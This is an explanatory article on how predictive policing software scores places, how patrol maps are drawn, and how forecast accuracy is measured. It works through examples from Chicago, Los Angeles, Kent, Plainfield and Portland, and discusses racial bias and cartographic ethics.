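The researchers divided the city into 36,480 cells, each 426 feet across, or roughly a block, and listed 24 features that might matter, including bars, bus stops, schools and foreclosed properties. For each feature, they recorded whether a cell was within two, four, six or eight blocks of one, and whether it was in an area with an unusually high density of them, measured at the same four distances. That made 192 yes-or-no variables. With so many, some will match the map of burglaries by chance, so the software fits a regression that pushes weak weights towards zero. It then adds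 and removes the surviving variables one at a time, looking for the best balance between fit and simplicity. Fifteen features remained, each with one distance and one weight.

To score a cell, the software adds up the weights of the features that apply to it and takes the exponential of the total, so the features' effects multiply. Being within two blocks of a foreclosed property, the strongest feature, has a weight of 1.385, which multiplies the expected number of burglaries by 4.0. Being within four blocks of a bus stop multiplies it by 1.29, and being in an area dense with bars by 1.22. A cell with only these three features has 4.0 × 1.29 × 1.22, or about 6.3, times the risk of a cell with none of the fifteen.

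The highest score in Chicago was 168.6. The model's formula predicts about 0.015 burglaries a year in a cell with none of the features, and therefore about 2.6 a year in the highest-scoring cell. A relative score is useful for ranking cells, but someone who sees only "168 times the risk" could easily overestimate how many burglaries happen there.

These scores hardly change from one day to the next, so risk terrain modelling cannot respond to a recent burglary. But the results can guide work on the places themselves, as in Newark, and Caplan and colleagues report that Chicago's police were working with other agencies on problem buildings.

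They also argue that the method can keep making forecasts without new crime data, so a successful patrol does not erase the reasons for the forecast. This is true once the weights are set, but the weights come from recorded burglaries. If residents near foreclosed houses report fewer of their burglaries, the weight for foreclosures will be too low everywhere. Three of the fifteen features are also residents' requests to the city about broken street lights, dark alleys and abandoned cars. A street where people have given up calling the city would get a lower score than its condition warrants.

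### Combining many inputs

HunchLab combined all of these ideas into one score. It was made by Azavea, a Philadelphia mapping company that had worked with the Rutgers researchers on automating risk terrain modelling, and was later bought by ShotSpotter. Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014) lists possible inputs that include past crime levels, near repeats, distance to features such as bars, socioeconomic indicators, time of day, school terms, sporting events and weather.

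Upturn, a US non-profit that surveyed predictive policing products, describes how HunchLab turned its input data into a score. The software divided a city into 500-foot cells and the past few years into hours. In Lincoln, Nebraska, this produced about 12,000 cells and 26,000 hours, or 312 million combinations, each with its inputs and the number of crimes that followed. No person could write rules for a table of that size, so HunchLab built them automatically with a method called gradient boosting.

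Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell has had any crime in the past year. The first tree makes a rough prediction from a random sample of the data, and each later tree predicts the remaining errors, until there are hundreds of trees containing tens of thousands of rules. With enough trees, the model would reproduce its training data almost perfectly, including chance patterns. HunchLab therefore set aside part of the data and looked for the number of trees that predicted that part best. A further step converted the results into expected numbers of crimes and corrected for regular errors, such as predictions that were always slightly too high on Thursdays.

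Azavea and the police department then agreed, as a matter of policy, on how much each type of crime should count and how much of it a patrol could prevent. Suppose the software predicts 0.05 burglaries and no assaults in one cell during a shift, and 0.02 burglaries and 0.005 assaults in another. If all crimes count the same, the first cell ranks higher. If an assault counts ten times as much as a burglary, the second ranks higher, with a score of 0.07 against 0.05. Neither ranking is more accurate, because they reflect different views of what the police are for.

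Azavea added data on things other than crime because crime records become distorted once police act on the forecasts. If patrols prevent crimes in a marked area, fewer crimes are recorded there, and a model based only on crime will lower the area's score. Patrols don't change the locations of bars and bus stops, so including them helps, but the decision trees still estimate the risk near a bar from the number of recorded crimes near bars. Weather is the same across a city on a given night, so it can change the ranking only if it affects some places more than others.

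Azavea's account of HunchLab's inputs changed over time. The 2014 document lists the "proximity and concentration of known offenders" among the patterns the system could use. In *Why We Sold HunchLab*, Azavea's founder says that the forecasts used no data about people, including arrests, gang status and criminal records, and that no police department had asked for any. He also says that all data contain bias, and that Azavea hoped to reduce it by using several independent sources. Police in Philadelphia, Lincoln, St. Louis County and several other places used HunchLab, and the Chicago police were its biggest customer by the time of the sale.

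### Neural networks and language models

Most recent research uses neural networks, which find their own combinations of inputs. Albors Zumel and colleagues tested a model that researchers had designed to predict rain from a series of radar images. It treats the city as a video in which each frame is a grid covering 12 hours. Each cell in the grid has 39 values, whereas a pixel in a colour video has three. One value shows whether a crime was recorded there. Twelve describe how many people visited different kinds of places, according to mobile phone data, and how varied those places were. The other 26 come from the census and cover income, education, employment, age, marital status, race and ethnicity.

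The network slides a small window over each frame, so that a cell's score depends on its neighbours, and keeps a running memory of earlier frames. It uses the last 2 or 14 days of data to predict which cells will have a crime in the next 12 hours. Combining the phone and census data gave the best results in all four cities. The longer history worked better for violent crime and the shorter one for property crime, which fits the idea that burglaries and car thefts come in short runs. But the researchers left out periods and areas with very little crime from both training and testing. A police force could not do that, because it would not know in advance which nights would be quiet.

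Other researchers replace the square grid with a network of places. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025) links regions of a city to their neighbours and predicts the number of crimes in each region for the next day. Its regions are three kilometres on a side, so each would hold 400 PredPol boxes. Forecasts at that scale might help a chief divide officers among districts, but they could not show which street to patrol.

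Measuring distance along streets is more promising for patrols than measuring it across a flat map. Two houses that stand back to back may be twenty metres apart on the map but a five-minute walk apart by road, yet an ordinary kernel density estimate (KDE) treats them as close neighbours. *Modeling Spatially Obfuscated Street-Crime Data using Log-Gaussian Cox Processes on Metric Graphs* (2026) describes a statistical model in which risk spreads along streets and through junctions. The model fitted and predicted four types of crime better than flat-surface models did, even though the published crime locations had been blurred. The paper also reports that the effect of bus stops varied by type of crime and that the effect of subway entrances was uncertain. A bus-stop weight estimated from burglaries should therefore not be reused for robberies.

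Researchers have also begun to try language models, with mixed results. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) tested three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on estimating income, population density and crime in small areas of three cities, without any training on the task. The models worked from lists of local places, with or without data on how people moved around. The movement data improved the income estimates fairly consistently, but it made the crime estimates better in some cases and worse in others. The paper suggests that crime is harder to estimate because records depend on each city's reporting habits. GPT-5.4's income estimates separated the richer parts of a city from the poorer ones but were nearly the same for neighbouring areas. A crime forecast with the same flaw would be useless for choosing between neighbouring blocks,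 though newer models may do better.

Other projects use language models to explain, simulate or predict crime. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes CriX, a system that looks up income and literacy rates, connects them to crime hot spots and writes an explanation for policymakers. *CrimeMind* (2025) simulates where crimes happen, using language-model agents guided by criminological theory. In *AutoGen Driven Multi Agent Framework for Iterative Crime Data Analysis and Prediction* (2025), agents exchanged messages about crime data for many rounds and then listed predicted hot spots. After fifty rounds, the list included a neighbourhood called Parkdale, and the stated reasons included its "high unemployment rates, and low-income demographics". An ETAS score is at least based on crimes recorded in the cell, whereas a forecast like the one for Parkdale can rest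 on a general belief about poor neighbourhoods, and its fluent explanation may make it more persuasive than it deserves to be.

No police force is publicly known to send out patrols based on any of these neural networks or language models. The methods police have used are older: density maps, ETAS, risk terrain modelling and HunchLab's decision trees. That may be changing without public notice, since vendors don't always publish how their forecasts work.

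### Why leaving out race does not remove it

PredPol's inputs include nothing about residents, so the software cannot treat two people in the same cell differently because of their race. People of one race may still be more likely than people of another to live in a marked cell, depending on where each group lives.

A hypothetical city of 20,000 people, half of them Black and half white, is divided into twenty areas of 1,000 people each. In the ten eastern areas 90% of residents are Black, and in the ten western areas 90% are white. The software marks the four areas with the highest scores, and three of them are in the east. The marked areas contain 2,800 Black residents and 1,200 white residents, which is 28% of the city's Black residents and 12% of its white residents. If every area were half Black and half white, any four areas the same software marked would contain 20% of each group.

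A racial gap appears when a city is segregated and scores are higher in one group's neighborhoods. The scores may be higher because more crime happens there, because more victims report it, or because police record it differently. The calculation is the same in each case. PredPol's formula, for example, fits a separate background rate, μ, for every block. Any lasting difference in recorded crime between a mostly Black block and a mostly white one therefore affects μ, without the software needing data on race.

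Removing other inputs that may correlate with race, such as income or foreclosures, does not solve the problem either. Using them may widen the gap, but a model without them still uses the address of every crime, and in a segregated city an address is a good clue to the race of the people who live there.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not determine which group will get more patrols. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, a largely segregated city, using real crime records and three scoring methods that had no information about race. These were PredPol's model and two kernel density estimates (KDEs), one based on a month of crimes and the other on a year. When they used all types of crime, both kinds of method tended over time to send more police to the average white neighbourhood than to the average Black one, the reverse of what The Markup found in PredPol's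 actual forecasts.

To make its output independent of race, the software would have to put race back into the calculation. Semsar and colleagues describe a later version of ETAS, also by Mohler, that adds a penalty when the forecasts depart from demographic parity, which here means that each racial group gets an equal share of police attention. In the imaginary city, parity would mean marking two areas in the east and two in the west, so that 20% of each group lives in a marked area. The software would have to drop the third-ranked eastern area and add a western one with a lower score. Mohler's version also gave up some accuracy for more equal treatment. Dropping the eastern area could spare its residents unwanted police attention or deny them protection, depending on what officers would do there and whether the score was right.

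## How the scores become a patrol map

In the Los Angeles trial, officers at roll call received a street map that marked the twenty highest-scoring cells with identical boxes. It did not show the cells' scores or any other cells.

Leaving out the scores hides some large differences and exaggerates tiny ones. If the twentieth cell scores 0.0412 and the next one 0.0409, the gap is 0.0003 crimes a day, or one extra crime about every nine years, yet the twentieth gets a box and the next is left unmarked, like any quiet street. The top cell might score 0.129, about three times as much as the twentieth, and get an identical box. Officers also cannot see from the sheet that even a score of 0.129 means only about one crime every eight days.

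The number of boxes was also fixed. Foothill is more than three times the size of Southwest, but each division had twenty boxes at a time, however much crime there was that week. A box therefore means that a cell ranked high within its own division that day, not that its risk passed a particular level. An unmarked cell in a busy division may have a higher score than a marked one in a quiet division.

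Mohler and colleagues had a good reason to keep the boxes plain, because officers received boxes placed by an analyst on randomly chosen days and a visible difference would have spoiled the comparison. But the plain design hid poor choices. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the analysts' boxes were in cells with no recorded crime at any point in the trial, and these boxes looked like the others.

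### Where the grid lines fall

Burglars break into four houses on the same day, one on each corner of a crossroads and all within 30 metres of it. Four grid cells meet at the crossroads, so each cell gets one burglary. If the person who set up the software had started the grid 75 metres further east, two cells would have two burglaries each. If the grid had also started 75 metres further north, one cell would have all four.

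The table shows the next day's scores, calculated with the formula and parameters from the ETAS example above. Each cell has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, and each burglary from the day before adds about 0.027.

| Position of the grid | Burglaries per cell | Score of each affected cell |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in each of four cells | 0.047 |
| Half a cell east | 2 in each of two cells | 0.074 |
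| Half a cell east and half a cell north | 4 in one cell | 0.129 |

A cell elsewhere with a background rate of 0.05 and no recent burglaries would outrank all four cells on the original grid, but it would rank below the crossroads on either of the other grids. The burglaries are the same in each case, so the ranking changes only because the grid lines have moved. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, and it applies to the size of the cells as well as their position.

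Mohler and colleagues could have estimated the best box size from the data, and they note that it generally shrinks as the number of recorded crimes grows. But for the same total area, many small boxes are harder to patrol than a few large ones. The 150-metre box was a compromise between fitting the crime data and being practical to patrol.

The position of the grid also affects how accurate the software appears. The trial counted a forecast as correct only if the crime happened inside a box, so a burglary just across the road counted as a miss, although an officer parked in the box might well have deterred it.

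A department could reduce the problem by scoring the city several times with the grid in different positions and averaging the results. With enough positions, the averaged map comes close to a kernel density estimate (KDE), which has no grid lines to move. Whoever draws the density map still has to decide where a hot spot ends.

### Edges and colours on a heat map

Suppose ten burglaries happened in one block of flats and none nearby, and the map shades every place with an estimated density above ten burglaries per square kilometre. With a bell-shaped kernel, the shaded circle extends 235 metres from the flats if the bandwidth is 100 metres, and 320 metres if the bandwidth is 300 metres. A house 280 metres away is outside the hot spot on the first map and inside it on the second. If the threshold is twenty instead of ten, the second map has no hot spot, because its estimated density peaks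 at about 18.

Colouring the map involves a similar choice. Suppose nine neighbourhoods have 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 18 burglaries. If green, yellow and red each cover an equal range of burglary counts (up to 6, 7 to 12, and 13 to 18), eight neighbourhoods are green and one is red. If each colour covers an equal number of neighbourhoods, the three with 5, 6 and 18 burglaries are red. Mapping software commonly offers both methods, and neither is a mistake. The second method always colours a third of the neighbourhoods red, however little crime the city has.

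Some German and Swiss police forces have used similar colours. Egbert and Leese (2021), in *Criminal Futures*, studied departments there that used PRECOBS, a program that raises an alert after a burglary that seems likely to lead to others nearby. The program draws a circle with a 400-metre radius around the burglary, covering slightly more area than all twenty boxes in a Los Angeles division combined. It can also divide the neighbourhood into tiles 250 metres wide, coloured from green to red by their number of past burglaries. Staff in several departments told the researchers that patrol officers went almost exclusively to the red tiles and neglected the yellow and green ones. Some departments concluded that the colours influenced patrols too strongly.

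### Editing the map by hand

A PRECOBS operator can change the map before anyone else sees it. The circle often cuts across main roads and parks, so operators can draw a new outline along large streets or railway tracks. They also choose how much of the surroundings to show. One told the researchers he might zoom in to leave out a motorway. Another recalled officers joking about a map that included a river and a sluice gate.

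The operator then puts the map into a one-page memo with the address, time and method of the burglary. Some memos add advice, such as sending uniformed officers at dusk and nobody on Sundays, when people tend to be home in the evening. The memo goes by email to a planning unit, which decides whether to act on it, and then to local stations. Most of the departments shorten it for patrol officers, who receive a larger map, the dates of the alert and a few details of the burglary.

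The handout does not show how reliable the underlying reports are. PRECOBS assumes that the risk of a repeat burglary falls quickly after about 72 hours. Investigators take longer than that to verify a record, so departments ran the software on a database meant for administering cases. One interviewee described entries with the wrong crime category, or with errors caused by a misunderstanding at four in the morning. Analysts checked the new entries each morning, but the map did not show what they had corrected or how confident they were in the alert. Egbert and Leese argue that each simplification makes the forecast harder to question, until a possible rise in risk looks like a certainty that crime will happen there. Their interviews are good evidence of how departments make these maps, but the study did not measure how often officers misread them.

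### What mapmakers object to

Cartographers were arguing about such choices before police had forecasting software. In 1991 the geographer Mark Monmonier criticised the "one-map solution", the habit of giving readers a single map when the same data could produce several. According to DiBiase (2025), in *Practical Geospatial Ethics*, Monmonier held that it is unethical for cartographers to risk misleading people when they know how to do better and have the technology. He thought printing costs had once been a reasonable excuse, but that computers had removed it.

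He proposed six remedies. Mapmakers should show a sequence of contrasting maps, let readers explore the data interactively, adopt professional standards that call for alternative views, and disclose the designs they tried and rejected. They should also teach readers to be sceptical, and set up places for criticism, such as a journal that reviews maps as critics review books. By his argument, a police department would look at several grid positions or bandwidths, and at the cells that just missed the cut-off, before choosing which patrol map to print. He also warned that software makes it easier to search for the map that best suits the mapmaker's case.

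Brian Harley, a historian of cartography, thought that better professional standards would not be enough. In the same journal issue, he criticized an earlier discussion among mapmakers for assuming that "cartographers know best", and argued that the debate had to include the social consequences of maps. His point applies to patrol maps because drawing several honest versions of a burglary map leaves the choice to map burglary unexamined. Residents may care more about who made that choice and who decided to respond with a patrol car.

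Brian Jordan Jefferson, a geographer at the University of Illinois, made this wider criticism of crime mapping in Chicago. He spent the summer of 2015 in Englewood, on the city's South Side, studying how police and residents used digital maps, according to the University of Illinois (2016). For a study published in 2018, he interviewed computer scientists involved with the police department's Predictive Analytics Group and analysed the city's technical documents. He concluded that predictive mapping entrenches racialised policing by making police records look scientifically valid and by linking them with other data about places, which gives officials new justifications for policing some districts differently. A companion article, *Digitize and punish*, argues that CLEARmap, the department's mapping application, gives its users a seemingly scientific way of reading the city as well as recording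 what it is like.

The grid and colour examples support Jefferson's first point, since an officer who sees a neat box has no reason to suspect that it depends on where the grid starts. But he studied how police officials use maps to justify what they do. He did not measure whether the maps changed where officers went, so the study cannot show that Chicago's police would have treated these districts differently without the maps.

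*Artificial intelligence studies in cartography* (Kang, Gao and Roth, 2024) reviews 101 papers on the use of AI in map design and raises five ethical challenges for GeoAI. It covers mapmaking in general, and some of the challenges fit patrol maps better than others.

The first is commodification, or turning maps, data and models into products for sale. Kang and colleagues worry about who owns these products and who can afford them, and ask what should happen to people's location data when a company goes bankrupt or merges. Police departments faced a version of that question when Geolitica closed and SoundThinking took over its customers.

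Responsibility for a misleading patrol map is hard to assign because so many people contribute to it. The fault could lie with the vendor, the analyst who checked the data, the commander who printed the map or the officer who relied on it. Kang and colleagues suggest involving the communities shown on the map in making it. They point out that the professional code for mapping specialists does not require deep engagement with those communities.

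Under privacy, they call predictive policing perhaps the most prominent example involving official data, and say that it has fairly drawn criticism as "a new form of racial and geographic profiling". Mapping students also seem to worry most about privacy. When DiBiase invited graduate students in 2023 to write about an important ethical challenge in the field, slightly more than half of the 70 who responded chose issues connected with the trade in personal location data. With PredPol, though, privacy is a secondary problem because the system's inputs were so limited. Its crime records did contain some personal information, since the address of a burglary is usually the victim's home, and the trial's system sent these records in encrypted form to outside servers every hour.

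Bias is a better fit. Kang and colleagues warn that a model can predict the wrong patterns when its data were collected by institutions that have targeted marginalised groups, and they again give predictive policing as the example. They cite Jefferson's study and one other work for both comments, but did not test a patrol map themselves.

Their last challenge covers transparency, explainability and provenance, which here means being able to trace how a model arrived at a particular map. ETAS does fairly well on explainability, since anyone with the crime records and the parameters could recalculate a box's score. Nobody could do that by hand with HunchLab's tens of thousands of rules. Residents rarely have the records or the parameters, so in practice they cannot check ETAS either.

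### Maps made in answer

Some critics have made their own maps, which geographers call counter-maps when they show a place from a perspective that official maps leave out. In *Mapping the Unequal Risk of Police Violence* (2022), Sedano and Hayner used forecasting methods to map where police in New York might kill people. They took the locations of deaths between 2000 and 2021 from Fatal Encounters, a journalist-founded database that draws on public records, paid researchers and volunteers.

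Sedano and Hayner analysed these locations with Maxent, a program that ecologists use to estimate where a species might live based on sightings. Maxent compares conditions at the known locations with conditions elsewhere. For a sloth, the conditions might be rainfall and forest. Sedano and Hayner used liquor stores, subway entrances, tree cover, racial segregation, the density of police stops, misdemeanour arrests, and fines for minor offences such as noise. Forecasting products use, or could use, many of these inputs.

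In the early results, conditions like those around the deaths of Black victims were concentrated in a few parts of the city, while those for white victims were spread widely. The density of stops under the police department's "stop and frisk" policy was by far the most important variable for both groups, accounting for 63% of the model for Black victims and 51% for white victims. Between 2006 and 2020, police made 7,869 stops of Black people on the block where those stops were densest, and 1,771 stops of white people on the block where those were densest. When the researchers removed stops from the model, the geographical patterns stayed similar because variables such as drug arrests took their place.

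These results do not establish that stops cause killings. Officers may both stop and kill more people in some areas because more officers work there, or because they encounter more armed people there. Maxent estimates how closely a place resembles the known locations, not the chance that a resident will be killed, so the colours on the two maps do not show how much greater one group's risk is. Sedano and Hayner openly copied the methods they criticise, including what they call the "sheen of objectivity". Their map is therefore open to the same questions about data and colours as a police map, although it treats police activity as the hazard.

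White Collar Crime Risk Zones is closer to satire. The New Inquiry, an online magazine, launched it in 2017, saying that ordinary predictive policing apps "criminalize poverty" while this one "criminalizes wealth". The map divides the United States into small cells and colours them by their predicted density of financial crime. Lavigne, Clifton and Tseng (2017) explain the method in *Predicting Financial Crime*, which is written like a serious technical paper. They trained a model on records of financial misconduct going back to 1964 from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokerage firms. As in risk terrain modelling, they added the locations of investment advisers, liquor licences and tax-exempt organisations.

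The user can select a cell in downtown Manhattan and see the most likely offences, their expected severity, a list of firms labelled "potential offenders" and a picture of a typical suspect. The makers produced these pictures by averaging the faces of 7,000 corporate executives from LinkedIn. The white paper reports 90.12% accuracy, but if most cells had no recorded offences, a model that marked none could score as high. It gives the size of a cell as 76 square metres in one place and 0.076 square kilometres, a thousand times larger, in another. It also says that "all entities within high risk zones are treated as uniformly suspicious", which is geographic profiling.

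Before any scoring, someone has to choose which crimes to forecast, and the map shows that this choice can move the red areas from poor neighbourhoods to a financial district. It is weaker as an argument against burglary maps. One of the map's makers called it "a troll" because financial crime is not tied to a location, Gliadkovskaya reported in the Daily Dot. A parked police car may well deter a burglar, but it will not stop a fraud inside a bank.

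### Whether a fuller map would change patrols

A plain map is practical because officers have to use it at once. A police employee told Egbert and Leese that the handout must be intuitive and suitable for everyday work, with "no frills". Officers said it helped them plan their routes, and one source thought it especially useful for younger colleagues who did not know the city well. Officers admitted paying little attention to extra information on the police intranet, and alerts sent by email got lost among other messages. They would probably pay no more attention to a sheet with scores, margins of error and three alternative grids.

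Officers also don't always treat the edges of a box as exact. One described entering an area from a particular street, working through it and sometimes going a street or two past the marked edge. If most officers patrol like that, the exact position of a box affects where they go less than the grid example suggests. The position of the grid still affects whether the crossroads gets a box at all.

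Experience with coloured tiles suggests that officers shown scores might concentrate on the highest-scoring cells. That would make sense if the top cell really had three times the risk of the twentieth, but not if its higher score came from where the grid lines were placed. The evidence on how officers respond consists of what police staff said about patrols, and the Los Angeles trial varied only who placed the boxes, not how they looked. A similar trial could test the effect of scores by giving officers the same twenty boxes every day and printing the scores on randomly chosen days.

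Alternative maps would probably be more useful to the analysts and planners who decide where to send patrols, since they have time to compare them. These staff could mark a place only if it ranked near the top for several positions of the grid, and officers would still receive a simple map. For officers, the most useful addition might be a line giving the expected number of crimes. An officer who knows that a box is expected to have one burglary every eight days has less reason to suspect the people walking through it. Nobody in the Los Angeles trial had that information.

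## How often the forecasts are right

A map box where one burglary is expected every eight days will have no burglary on most days, however good the forecast is, so accuracy is hard to sum up in one number. Journalists have described one crime forecasting system as 90% accurate and another as right less than 1% of the time, but both descriptions can fit the same forecast.

Suppose that software divides a city into 10,000 equal cells and marks 1,000 of them for the next shift. Ten crimes follow, all in different cells, and eight of those cells are marked. There are several ways to score this forecast:

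- The hit rate is the share of marked boxes that had a crime. Here it is 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8%.
- The capture rate is the share of crimes that fell in marked boxes. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The predictive accuracy index (PAI) is the capture rate divided by the share of the area marked. The software marked 10% of the city, so the PAI is 80 divided by 10, or 8. The boxes had eight times as much crime as an average area of the same size.
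- Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all cells that the forecast got right. It was right about 8 marked cells and 8,998 unmarked ones, which is 90%.

The share of cells a map gets right means little when crimes are this rare. A map that marked no cells would have been right for 9,990 of 10,000, or 99.9%. The capture rate can also mislead, because a map that marked the whole city would capture every crime.

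### Why a good forecast usually finds nothing

In the ETAS example above, cell A had an expected 0.069 crimes for the day. If crimes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.069), or 6.7%. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the cell has no crime on about fourteen days out of fifteen. For a twelve-hour shift, the chance of at least one crime is about 3.4%.

A low hit rate therefore does not prove that the software ranked the cells badly. If the average cell in the city has 0.007 crimes a day, cell A, with 0.069, has about ten times the normal risk. The map is no better than chance if the average is 0.069. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with other places or other methods.

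The hit rate still matters to people in the forecast areas. Weisburd told The Markup that forecasting crimes where none occur is "a destructive issue", because bad things can happen wherever police go. Even if its forecasts rank places by risk very well, a department could decide that too many visits are wasted when fourteen in fifteen are to places where no forecast crime occurs.

### Forecasts that officers never saw

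Patrols can distort a test of accuracy, because an officer in a forecast box may prevent the crime that would have proved the forecast right. Mohler and colleagues dealt with this through silent tests, which score forecasts that officers did not receive. In Kent, they compared PredPol's model with a police analyst on the same 58 days in early 2013, and nobody patrolled from either map. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day which map officers would get, and the researchers scored the other one. That gave them 117 days each for the model and the analyst.

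Each method had twenty boxes per shift in each division. The table shows the share of recorded crimes that fell in each method's boxes. As a simple benchmark, the researchers also scored a map of the cells with the most crimes in the previous seven days.

| Division | Share of area marked | PredPol's model | Analyst | Seven-day map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
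| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The model captured 1.4 times as much crime as the analyst in Maidstone, 1.7 times in Sevenoaks and 2.2 times in Southwest. These gains are unlikely to be pure luck, but the counts behind them are small. In Sevenoaks, the model captured 39 crimes and the analyst 23. In all three divisions, more than nine crimes in ten happened outside the model's boxes.

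The model's hit rate was also low. Over 117 days with two shifts a day, it marked about 4,680 boxes in Southwest, and 46 crimes occurred in them, so at most 1% of the boxes had a crime. In Maidstone, at most 2.6% did.

The PAI, by contrast, was 85.2 in Maidstone and only 3.5 in Southwest, but the model did not do 24 times better in Kent. Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres, more than eleven times the area of Southwest, so twenty boxes cover a much smaller share of it, which raises the PAI. Even a perfect map of Southwest could not have scored above 76, because its boxes covered 1.32% of the division. Mohler and colleagues accept that comparing PAI between regions is problematic and instead compare methods within the same place.

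The analysts were a weak benchmark for the model, because none of the three did significantly better than the seven-day map, and in Southwest the map captured more crime than the analyst. The model beat the seven-day map everywhere, by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. But the researchers did not compare it with the most obvious alternative, a ranking of cells by their crimes over the past year. The model's list barely changed from day to day, so a yearly count might have done almost as well. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar model beat long-term maps of homicide, but that does not show the same would be true for burglary and car theft.

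Five of the seven researchers were founders or advisers of PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The analysts and the software selected their boxes before the crimes happened, which protects against some kinds of bias, but the researchers could still have chosen a comparison that favoured the software.

### Plainfield's unused boxes

The Markup tested the company's forecasts independently. Plainfield bought the software, but its police told reporters that they never used it to direct patrols, so the city accidentally ran something close to a silent test. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software produced 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield, or 80 a day. Each forecast was for one type of crime in one box during a shift of just over eleven hours.

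The reporters left out 129 boxes where the department had logged a patrol, because the officers might have deterred a crime. That left 23,631 boxes. They counted a forecast as correct if the police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift. They enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses.

Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a crime of the predicted type, a hit rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Including the 129 patrolled boxes, which had been left out, made no significant difference. When the reporters accepted any type of crime as a match, the rate rose to 18%, but that total included drug possession and fraud, which a patrol looking for burglars is not meant to prevent.

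Plainfield was sold 80 boxes a day but recorded only 336 crimes of the forecast types in those 297 days, or slightly more than one a day, so a low hit rate was guaranteed. If each crime could match only one box, even a perfect forecast would have had a hit rate of 1.4%. The true ceiling was a little higher, because some boxes overlapped and one crime could match several. The headline figure therefore reflects the number of boxes as much as the quality of the ranking. It is also not far below the 1% ceiling on the hit rate in Southwest, in a trial that PredPol's founders regard as a success.

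The capture rate is more informative. The forecasts captured 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, and 8 of the 116 burglaries, or 7%. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not report how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have captured or what share of the city the boxes covered. It also did not test another method on the same days. Because The Markup published its data and code, other researchers could make these comparisons.

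The analysis is strong evidence that the product was of little practical use in Plainfield. It is weaker evidence about other cities, because only one of the 38 departments supplied enough patrol data for such a test. Even in Plainfield, the data show where officers reported being, so officers may have been in some of the boxes counted as unpatrolled. The company had warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

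A single success is also weak evidence. The company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted location. He may well have been right, since the software did match 20 robberies and assaults, but with more than 23,000 prediction boxes, some matches were bound to happen.

### A contest on crimes that had not happened yet

The fairest way to compare methods is to have them all forecast the same future period. The National Institute of Justice did this in 2017 with a contest that offered up to $1.2 million in prizes. Contestants received five years of records of calls to the police in Portland, Oregon, and had until 28 February to submit maps for periods that began the next day and lasted from one week to three months. They forecast burglary, car theft, street crime, and all calls combined. They could choose their own grid, but had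 to mark between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of a city that covers nearly 148 square miles.

The judges awarded half the prizes for PAI and half for the prediction efficiency index (PEI). The PEI is the number of crimes a forecast captured divided by the largest number that any map with the same grid and area could have captured. A forecast that captures one of twenty burglaries has a PEI of 0.05 if a perfect map could have captured all twenty.

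Hunt (2018), in *NIJ’s Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, reported that the institute tested 62 algorithms and that none did well across all crime types and periods. One of the most successful teams described its results in detail. Mohler and Porter, in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, give the following figures for March 2017, each from the better of their two models:

| Type of call | Captured | Total | Capture rate | PAI |
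|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 4 | 93 | 4% | 25.3 |
| Car theft | 21 | 273 | 8% | 45.4 |
| Street crime | 405 | 2,680 | 15% | 89.1 |

Street crime is much easier to forecast because it is common and keeps happening in the same places. Burglary scores can depend on a single crime. In the first week, the better model captured one of twenty burglaries, for a PAI of 29.5. Capturing two would have doubled the score, and capturing none would have made it zero.

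In one of the two models, the most useful inputs for forecasting burglaries were counts of other kinds of calls, because burglaries were too rare to show a clear pattern. This is statistically sensible, but a neighbourhood whose residents often call the police about anything could get more boxes for burglary, whether or not it has more burglaries.

Mohler and Porter also had their software rotate and shift the grid to get the best score on past data. For burglary, this raised the PAI by a third, from 13.6 to 18.1, with the same type of model. Hunt found that entries with smaller cells had higher PAI scores but not higher PEI scores. He warned that switching to smaller cells might make a department's forecasts look better without improving them.

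The choice of measure can change which areas a forecast marks. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods*, give the example of a forecast that captures 10% of crime in 0.4% of the city, for a PAI of 25. Either doubling the crimes captured or halving the area marked would raise the PAI to 50, but only the first captures more crime. To score well when there are few crimes to forecast, a contestant should mark the smallest area the rules allow if aiming for PAI and the largest if aiming for PEI. Flaxman and colleagues chose PEI, Mohler and Porter chose PAI, and both teams won prizes.

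### Where the 90% comes from

In 2022 Victor Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a model that searches for links between crimes in different parts of a city. They divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across. Their software estimated whether events in one tile helped predict events in another, for each pair of tiles and each delay of up to 60 days, which gave about 2.6 billion possible links. It combined the useful ones to forecast, a week ahead, whether a tile would have a violent or property crime.

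The 90% figure is the model's average "area under the curve", or AUC. For one tile, an AUC of 90% means that the model gives a randomly chosen day with a crime a higher score than a randomly chosen day without one nine times out of ten. Guessing would give 50%. The figure is not the share of forecasts that come true. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, nevertheless wrote that the algorithm "touts 90% accuracy".

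The share of Chicago alerts that came true was at best 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. That is still far higher than Plainfield's half a percent, but the Chicago model had a much easier task:

- A Chicago tile has four times the area of a PredPol box.
- A forecast counted as correct if the crime happened a day early or a day late, a window of three days instead of eleven hours.
- The categories were broad, so any burglary, theft or car theft counted as a property crime.
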